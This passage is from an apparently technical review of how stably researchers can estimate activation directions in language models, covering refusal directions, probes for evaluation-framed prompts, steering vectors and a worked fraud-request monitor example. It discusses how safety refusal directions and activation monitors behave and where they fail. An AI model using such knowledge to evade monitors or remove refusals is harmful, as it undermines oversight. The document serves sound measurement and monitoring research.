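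In another test, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned on data that was 20 percent unsafe and removed the candidate subspace from the weight change. Harmfulness fell, but so did accuracy in mathematics. They also compared the main directions of the weight changes. Safety training and harmful fine-tuning never had the largest overlap, although they might be expected to share directions because they have opposite effects on safety.

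The activation test used 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets, one of mathematics problems and two of harmful text. For each pair of datasets, Ponkshe and colleagues measured the share of the smaller activation subspace that lay inside the larger one. In some cases, the mathematics subspace overlapped with a harmful-text subspace more than the two harmful-text subspaces overlapped with each other.

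High overlap between the subspaces spanned by harmful and harmless prompts' activations is weak evidence against a safety direction, because two groups can span the same subspace and still be easy to separate. Suppose harmful prompts have activations near $u$ and harmless ones near $-u$. Both groups span the same line, so the overlap is 1, but the sign of the projection onto $u$ separates them perfectly. The measure also averages over dimensions, so if two 100-dimensional subspaces differ in only one direction, the overlap falls by at most 0.01.

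The overlap results are therefore compatible with the finding by Wang and colleagues that a single direction can control safety refusals. A direction can control refusal and also matter for other tasks. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions exist in a given model, at particular layers and for particular prompts, but dispute that they form a stable subspace used only for safety. Their weight experiments are good evidence against defences that rely on protecting or filtering such a subspace without affecting useful learning, but they did not test how precisely researchers can estimate a refusal direction.

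### Which uses need a stable direction

Interpretation requires the strongest evidence. To claim that a model represents refusal along a particular direction, a researcher needs a stable estimate and evidence that other directions with the same effect do not explain the behaviour equally well. Measuring more aspects of behaviour helps, as it did with the refusal styles, because fewer directions will match on all of them.

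A direction used for monitoring must be stable along every axis on which activations vary, including those that later layers ignore. Suppose harmful and harmless requests have means of 1 and −1 on the first axis with a standard deviation of 1, and both vary on the second axis with a standard deviation of 3. A monitor that uses $(1,0)$ has an AUC of 0.92. If later layers ignore the second axis, $(1,1)$ works equally well as a steering vector, but a monitor that uses it has an AUC of only 0.67.

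Comparisons between models also require a fixed direction or a fixed recipe for computing one. The refusal alignment score depends on the cosine between activations and a direction. If an analyst added a perpendicular vector of equal length to the direction, and the activations had no component along that vector, a cosine of 0.35 would fall to 0.25. Steering with the new direction might have the same effect, but scores from the two directions would not be comparable.

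Steering may need only a stable effect, which can be easier to get than a stable direction. Suppose the noise is spread equally over 30 directions and the behaviour's gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with the true mean difference. With 32 prompts per class and a noise ratio of 24, two estimates would typically be 55 degrees apart. The typical error in each estimate's first-order effect would still be at most about a third of that effect, and at Gemma's noise ratio of 2.7 it would be at most about 11 percent. These error figures apply only to the behaviour with that gradient. Two estimates could give the same refusal rate and still differ in side effects or in the reasons the model gives for refusing.

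## What the cases show about measuring instability

A researcher with 32 prompt pairs could report a stability of 0.80 or 0.28 for the same direction. Comparing the direction with one recomputed from a resample of the same pairs gives 0.80, while comparing the directions computed from two halves of the data gives 0.28. Each measure of stability has its own scale and misses some kinds of error.

### One direction, four cosines

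Let $r = R/n$ be the noise ratio divided by the number of prompts per class (or pairs). By the earlier formulas, a difference in means has an expected cosine of $1/\sqrt{1+r}$ with the population direction and $1/(1+r)$ with an independent estimate. Each half of the data has $n/2$ prompts, so the split-half cosine is $1/(1+2r)$.

A bootstrap cosine is the average cosine between the original direction and directions estimated from resamples of the same data. Each resample draws $n$ prompts with replacement from the original $n$, so some prompts appear several times and about 37 percent are left out.

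Let the original estimate be $\hat v = \Delta + e$, and let the resample give $\hat v^* = \hat v + e^*$. The prompts in hand have about the same variance as the population, so $e^*$ is about as long as $e$, and it is nearly perpendicular to $\hat v$. In units of $\|\Delta\|^2$, the squared lengths are $1+r$ for $\hat v$ and $1+2r$ for $\hat v^*$, and the dot product is $1+r$. Therefore

$$\cos^2(\hat v^*,\hat v) \approx \frac{(1+r)^2}{(1+r)(1+2r)} = \frac{1+r}{1+2r}.$$

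As $r$ grows, this falls towards 1/2, not 0. Even an estimate that is pure noise has a bootstrap cosine of about 0.71, because the resample reuses the noise in the original estimate.

| $r = R/n$ | Cosine to population direction | Two independent samples | Split halves | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 1.3 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
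| 4 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| no signal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

A bootstrap cosine $b$ converts to a cosine with the population direction by

$$\cos(\hat v,\Delta) \approx \sqrt{2-\frac{1}{b^2}}.$$

Reblitz-Richardson called a direction stable if its bootstrap cosine was above 0.8. For a difference in means, a bootstrap cosine of 0.8 would correspond to an angle of 49 degrees between the estimate and the population direction. For moral dilemmas, which had only 16 training pairs each, Reblitz-Richardson lowered the threshold to 0.7, and 239 of 240 combinations of dilemma and layer passed. The floor for a difference in means with 16 pairs is $\sqrt{16/31} = 0.72$, so directions from randomly labelled pairs would typically pass too.

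### Classifiers have a different floor

Reblitz-Richardson's directions are classifier weights, so these conversions do not apply exactly. The floor for a classifier depends on how it is trained. Suppose the classes do not differ and the paired differences are nearly perpendicular to each other, as noise in many dimensions tends to be.

- After a short run of plain gradient descent from zero, the weights are proportional to the mean difference, and the floor is 0.71.
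- A classifier that maximises the margin between the classes ignores repeated examples. A resample of 32 pairs contains about 64 percent of the distinct pairs, so the floor is $\sqrt{0.64} = 0.80$, which is exactly the threshold for stability.
- Reblitz-Richardson trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each coordinate. If every coordinate moved by the same amount, the floor would be 0.50.

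The general warning also applies to classifiers, because their resamples reuse the original noise too, but no single threshold applies to all classifiers. To find the floor for a particular classifier, a researcher can randomly swap the labels within pairs and run the same bootstrap.

Classifier directions may also be less stable than mean differences from the same data. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) estimated directions for positive and negative sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba texts. The mean difference had a higher split-half cosine than the classifier's weights in all 23 combinations of model, language and token averaging that they could compare.

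### Resampling the unit that varies

All of these formulas assume that the resampled units are independent. Prompts that share a template, topic or author are not independent, and resampling them one by one misses the effect of what they share.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) gives the clearest example. It studies directions that separate prompts announcing an evaluation from prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings of each kind and used the same task texts to estimate a direction for each of the 36 pairs of framings. When the pair was fixed, directions from disjoint halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of 68 degrees.

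The direction estimated from just one task had a cosine of 0.99 with the direction estimated from all the tasks, because each task appears in both groups and mostly cancels out of the difference between them. A bootstrap over tasks would therefore have shown nearly perfect stability.

Noël attributes 27 percent of the variance in the directions to a part common to all combinations, 40 percent to the evaluation framing and 32 percent to the deployment framing. These percentages imply a cosine of only about 0.27 between directions with neither framing in common. The average cosine across all pairs is higher because each combination shares one framing with 10 of the other 35.

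The choice of framing also affected comparisons between models. Noël scored four Qwen2.5 models by how well each direction separated test items and computed the share of score variance that reflects consistent differences between the models. This share was 0.018 for one combination of framings and one set of tasks. It would rise to only 0.021 with unlimited tasks, but to 0.541 with unlimited framings.

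Noël varied the framings deliberately, so the prompts that different researchers happen to write may vary less. Another group's published prompts also varied in wording from item to item but gave different results. A single item gave a cosine of only 0.14, while the split-half cosine was 0.93.

In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) estimated emotion directions in Moshi, a model that can listen and speak at the same time. Each direction was the mean activation for an emotion minus the mean for neutral speech. Kuli had 800 recordings per emotion from ten speakers, split the speakers into two groups of five, and compared the directions from each group. The cosine between them was 0.65 for anger and 0.60 for happiness.

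Too few recordings cannot explain such low values. If all recordings were independent, 400 per half would give a cosine of 0.94 even at a noise ratio of 24. For $K$ speakers with $m$ recordings each, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\|e\|^2 = \frac{1}{K}\left(S_{\text{between}}+\frac{S_{\text{within}}}{m}\right),$$

where $S_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between speakers and $S_{\text{within}}$ the variance between recordings of one speaker. More recordings reduce only the second term. Cosines of 0.60 to 0.65 with five speakers per half imply a noise ratio of about 3 per speaker. A cosine of 0.95 with the population direction would then take 25 to 31 speakers.

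The split by speaker also changed how distinct the emotion directions seemed. The anger direction from one group of speakers had a cosine of 0.60 with the surprise direction from the other, almost as high as the cosine between the two groups' anger directions. After correction for noise, the estimated cosine between the population directions for anger and surprise is above 0.9. The mean directions for anger, happiness and surprise were almost the same, but a classifier could still tell these emotions apart in speakers it had not seen, with 68 percent accuracy at the best layer compared with 33 percent by chance.

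Scherbakov and colleagues made a similar comparison across halves for their 1,036 concepts. Using the sine of the angle as the distance, they found that the distance from each concept to its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the concept's estimated noise. The same ratio for anger in Moshi would be about 1.3. But both halves in their test contained stories from the same language models, so the noise estimate leaves out differences between sources.

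Said and colleagues had 25 topics with four pairs each. They used ten topics to choose a layer and repeatedly split the other 15 into groups of seven and eight. Keeping each topic in one group prevents its particular vocabulary from counting as agreement between the groups. However, each author wrote a separate block of topics, so the split cannot separate the effect of the topic from that of the author.

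The sources also need to be independent of each other. Said and colleagues compared directions from native Hausa and Yoruba texts with directions from the same texts after translation into English and back. All 15 cosines were higher than they could be if the two sets measured the same direction with independent noise. The translated texts probably carried over the noise of the originals.

### Cluster bootstraps

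A cluster bootstrap resamples whole sources with replacement, keeping all the prompts from each. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics*, used one to test whether directions for mathematical structures show which structure is a special case of another. In one model, 56 percent of 520 pairs of structures had the predicted order.

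The 520 pairs involve only 97 structures, so many pairs share a member and are not independent. Gangloff resampled structures instead of pairs and got an interval of 47 to 65 percent, which includes chance. Treating the pairs as independent would give a narrower 95 percent interval, from about 52 to 60 percent, that excludes chance.

With few sources, the floor of the bootstrap cosine is slightly higher, at $\sqrt{K/(2K-1)}$ for $K$ sources, or 0.73 for eight. A resample can also contain the same source twice. If a researcher splits such a resample into halves, both copies have to go into the same half so that the halves don't share data.

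When a design crosses two sets of framings, a bootstrap should resample each set separately. Noël's 36 combinations pair each of six evaluation framings with each of six deployment framings. Treating them as 36 independent prompts raised the estimated reliability of the full design from 0.257 to 0.629.

The table compares the main cases. All the estimates are differences in means, except Reblitz-Richardson's classifier weights.

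| Source | Sample behind each direction | Measure | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joad and colleagues | 32 prompts per class | reference from a large pool | 0.96 |
| Joad and colleagues | 32 per class, one category or dataset | repeated samples | 0.956 to 0.990 |
| *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* | 150 pairs | reference from 500 pairs, including the 150 | above 0.95 for most behaviours |
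| Reblitz-Richardson | 32 pairs | bootstrap over pairs | 0.74 to 0.80 in early layers |
| Said and colleagues, English | 28 or 32 pairs | halves split by topic | 0.74 to 0.87 |
| Said and colleagues, Yoruba | 28 or 32 pairs | halves split by topic | 0.10 to 0.40 |
| Kuli | 400 recordings, 5 speakers | halves split by speaker | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Noël | fixed framings | halves split by task | 0.9995 |
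| Noël | different framings | between framings | 0.37 |

Comparing directions from small samples with one estimated from the full dataset shows how the error falls as the sample grows, but it makes small samples look too accurate when both come from the same pool of prompts. Comparing directions from two halves of the data avoids this bias because the halves share no prompts, but each direction is then estimated from half as much data. Neither method captures variation between prompt sets unless the directions being compared come from different sources.

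In Reblitz-Richardson's data, directions for the six moral concepts estimated from an independent set of vignettes had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the original directions. Bootstrapping over the original pairs could not have revealed this gap. Part of it is sampling error, because the second set had just five vignettes per concept. If the vignettes were as noisy as Scherbakov and colleagues' unmatched stories, correcting for that error would roughly double the cosines, but they would still be below 0.5.

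### Choosing the right null

A permutation null repeats the whole analysis with shuffled labels. If the sources contain both classes, the labels should be shuffled within each source. If each source belongs to one class, all of its prompts have to be relabeled together, because shuffling the labels of individual prompts would split similar prompts between the classes and make the null too easy to beat.

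Many papers use random directions as the null instead. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* reports that the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.020 in the models it covers, so a cosine of 0.1 would be at least five standard deviations from zero. But noise in real activations is concentrated in fewer directions than this null assumes. If the noise is spread equally over 30 directions, the cosine between two mean differences computed with shuffled labels has a standard deviation of about 0.18, and a cosine of 0.3 is less than two standard deviations from zero.

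Even shuffled labels may be too weak a baseline for a claim about what two directions share. Reblitz-Richardson found an average cosine of 0.26 among the six moral directions and compared it with the average among six unrelated concepts, such as tense and topic. That average was 0.01 when each concept had its own matched neutral sentences, as the moral ones did, and 0.53 when all six shared one pool of neutral sentences. Sharing a comparison group can therefore raise the cosine between unrelated concepts to about 0.5, as the geometry of Joad and colleagues' shared benign pool also suggests.

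A permutation test also needs enough distinct permutations to make a small p-value possible. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the six moral concepts fall into the two groups of three that a psychological theory predicts. There are only ten ways to split six concepts into two groups of three, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, and the test could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05.

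A permutation test can show that the classes differ, but not that the same direction will appear in other datasets. The event directions that Wei and colleagues found in videos passed such a test by a wide margin. Yet in one of their models, the top directions from three datasets had pairwise cosines of −0.01, 0.06 and 0.09.

A stable direction can also track the wrong property. Said and colleagues rejected any layer where the sentiment direction had an absolute cosine of 0.15 or more with a direction for text length. Without this rule, they would have chosen layer 2 for Yoruba in one model. The split-half cosine at that layer was 0.94, but the sentiment direction's absolute cosine with the length direction was 0.997.

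### Stability scores for subspaces

Comparing subspaces vector by vector can be misleading, and so can averaging their principal angles. The table compares four measures on three ways that two estimates of a five-dimensional subspace could differ.

| Difference between the estimates | Average cosine, vector by vector | Average squared cosine of the principal angles | 1 minus average sine | Largest angle |
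|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vectors change places | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0° |
| All five dimensions tilt by 27° | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 27° |
| One dimension is lost, four stay the same | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90° |

The average squared cosine is the same when the whole subspace tilts moderately as when one dimension is lost completely. The score based on sines rates the lost dimension as better than the tilt.

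In *Neural FOXP2*, Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use both averages in different places. The version in their main text compares every pair of bootstrap resamples $b$ and $b'$ and takes the median of

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(P_bP_{b'})}{k},$$

where $P_b$ is the matrix that projects onto the subspace from resample $b$ and $k$ is the rank. This is the average squared cosine. Their results table gives a bootstrap stability of 0.91 for the full method. If that is the same score, a ten-dimensional subspace could come within 0.01 of it with one dimension missing.

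Two resamples share the noise of the original data, so this score also has a floor. For a single mean difference, the cosine between two resamples is $(1+r)/(1+2r)$. For pure noise, the cosine falls to 0.5 and its square to 0.25. Singular vectors have no formula this simple, so their floor has to be estimated from a permutation null.

Wei and colleagues used a better comparison when they tested whether rough labels for whole videos could recover the subspace they had estimated from exact event times. They compared the overlap between those two subspaces with the overlap between subspaces estimated from two halves of the exactly labelled data. Even a perfect method could not be expected to produce much more overlap than there was between the halves.

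### Measuring behaviour instead

A change in behaviour shows whether an error in the direction matters for a particular use, but large differences between directions can leave behaviour mostly unchanged. In Yoruba, a classifier predicted sentiment with 62.5 percent accuracy at a layer where the mean difference had a split-half cosine of only 0.10.

Averages over prompts can also hide disagreement between directions. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, directions from different prompt formats performed similarly on average, although the cosines between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The correlations between their effects on individual prompts varied much more, and some were negative. Researchers should therefore compare the effects of two directions prompt by prompt as well as on average.

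The measure of behaviour must not depend on the direction under test. Gangloff steered two models towards mathematical concepts, then projected the resulting text's activations onto the concept's direction and used another language model to judge which of two texts was more about the concept. Inserting one relevant sentence raised the projection by 0.15 standard deviations, and the judge model detected the difference. Steering raised the projection by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge model detected almost no difference. The projection alone would have suggested that steering worked better than adding a relevant sentence.

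Tests of how steering changes behaviour also need a null comparison. Kuli steered Moshi with four random directions of the same length as the emotion directions, and the mix of emotions in its speech hardly changed. The effects of the emotion directions therefore depended on the specific directions, not just on their length. However, steering towards anger produced speech that an emotion classifier rated as happy more than angry.

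### A measurement procedure

These results suggest an order of work for anyone who wants to report how stable a direction is.

1. Fix the target population: the model, the token position, the estimator and the range of prompt sources that the direction should cover.
2. Collect prompts from several independent sources, keep each source whole in every split, and set some sources aside for the final test.
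3. Estimate the noise ratio $R$ within sources, and compare directions between sources.
4. Report split-half agreement by source for every layer and rank under consideration. Use the cosine for a single direction and all the principal angles for a subspace.
5. Shuffle the labels within each source, repeat the analysis, and compare the results.
6. Let each half choose its own layer, position and rank, and compare the final directions.
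7. Test the direction's effect on the sources set aside, and report each source separately.

Suppose a company wants a direction to flag requests for help with fraud (all numbers here are invented). It has 12 datasets by different authors, each with 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, and sets four aside. It considers layers 12, 16 and 20.

At layer 16, directions from two halves of one dataset, with 20 prompts per class each, have an average cosine of 0.875. This gives

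$$R = 20\left(\frac{1}{0.875}-1\right) \approx 2.9.$$

Directions estimated from different datasets, with 40 prompts per class in each, have an average cosine of 0.67. Sampling error multiplies the cosine by $1/(1+2.9/40) = 0.93$. With unlimited prompts the cosine would still be only about 0.72, so most of the disagreement comes from differences between the datasets.

The company then splits the eight datasets into two groups of four in all 35 possible ways and computes the average direction for each group. For rank 2, it takes the top two singular vectors of each group's four dataset directions.

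| Layer | Split-half cosine, rank 1 | 95th percentile with shuffled labels | Largest angle, rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 81° |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 74° |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 77° |

The single direction is far above the null at every layer. Since the company will pick the best layer, the fair comparison is with the best-layer values from the shuffles, whose 95th percentile is 0.37. The second dimension hardly recurs, with an angle of 74 degrees (a cosine of 0.28), so the company keeps only the first.

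The cosine of 0.89 is between directions computed from four datasets each. The Spearman–Brown correction gives an estimated cosine of $\sqrt{2(0.89)/1.89} = 0.97$ between the direction from all eight datasets and the direction that the sources share. Splitting the prompts within each dataset would have given a split-half cosine of 0.98 instead of 0.89, because both halves would have contained prompts from all eight datasets.

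Averaging over 35 splits does not make up for having only eight datasets. To estimate the uncertainty, the company can use the jackknife, as Said and colleagues did with topics. It leaves out each of the $K$ datasets in turn and computes

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{K-1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(T_{(-j)}-\bar T\right)^2},$$

where $T_{(-j)}$ is the split-half cosine without dataset $j$ and $\bar T$ is the average of these values. If the eight values are 0.84, 0.86, 0.87, 0.87, 0.87, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.89, the standard error is 0.04. The 95 percent interval around 0.89 is then about 0.80 to 0.98.

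So far, both halves have used the same layer. When the layer is chosen separately for each half, the choices match in 70 percent of the splits, and the cosine in those splits averages 0.89. In the rest it averages 0.50, which brings the overall average down to 0.77. That is the figure to report if another team would have to choose the layer again. If the company publishes layer 16 as part of the recipe, 0.89 is the relevant figure, though it is slightly too high because the layer was chosen using the same datasets.

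On the four held-out datasets, the direction separates harmful from harmless requests with AUCs of 0.94, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.78. The average is 0.89, but with only four datasets its 95 percent interval extends about 0.12 either way, so the company knows little about how well the monitor would work on a new kind of fraud request. The dataset with the AUC of 0.78 is the one to examine first.

Unlimited prompts from the same eight datasets would raise the direction's cosine similarity to the shared direction only from 0.970 to 0.976. Eight more datasets of the same size would raise it to 0.985.
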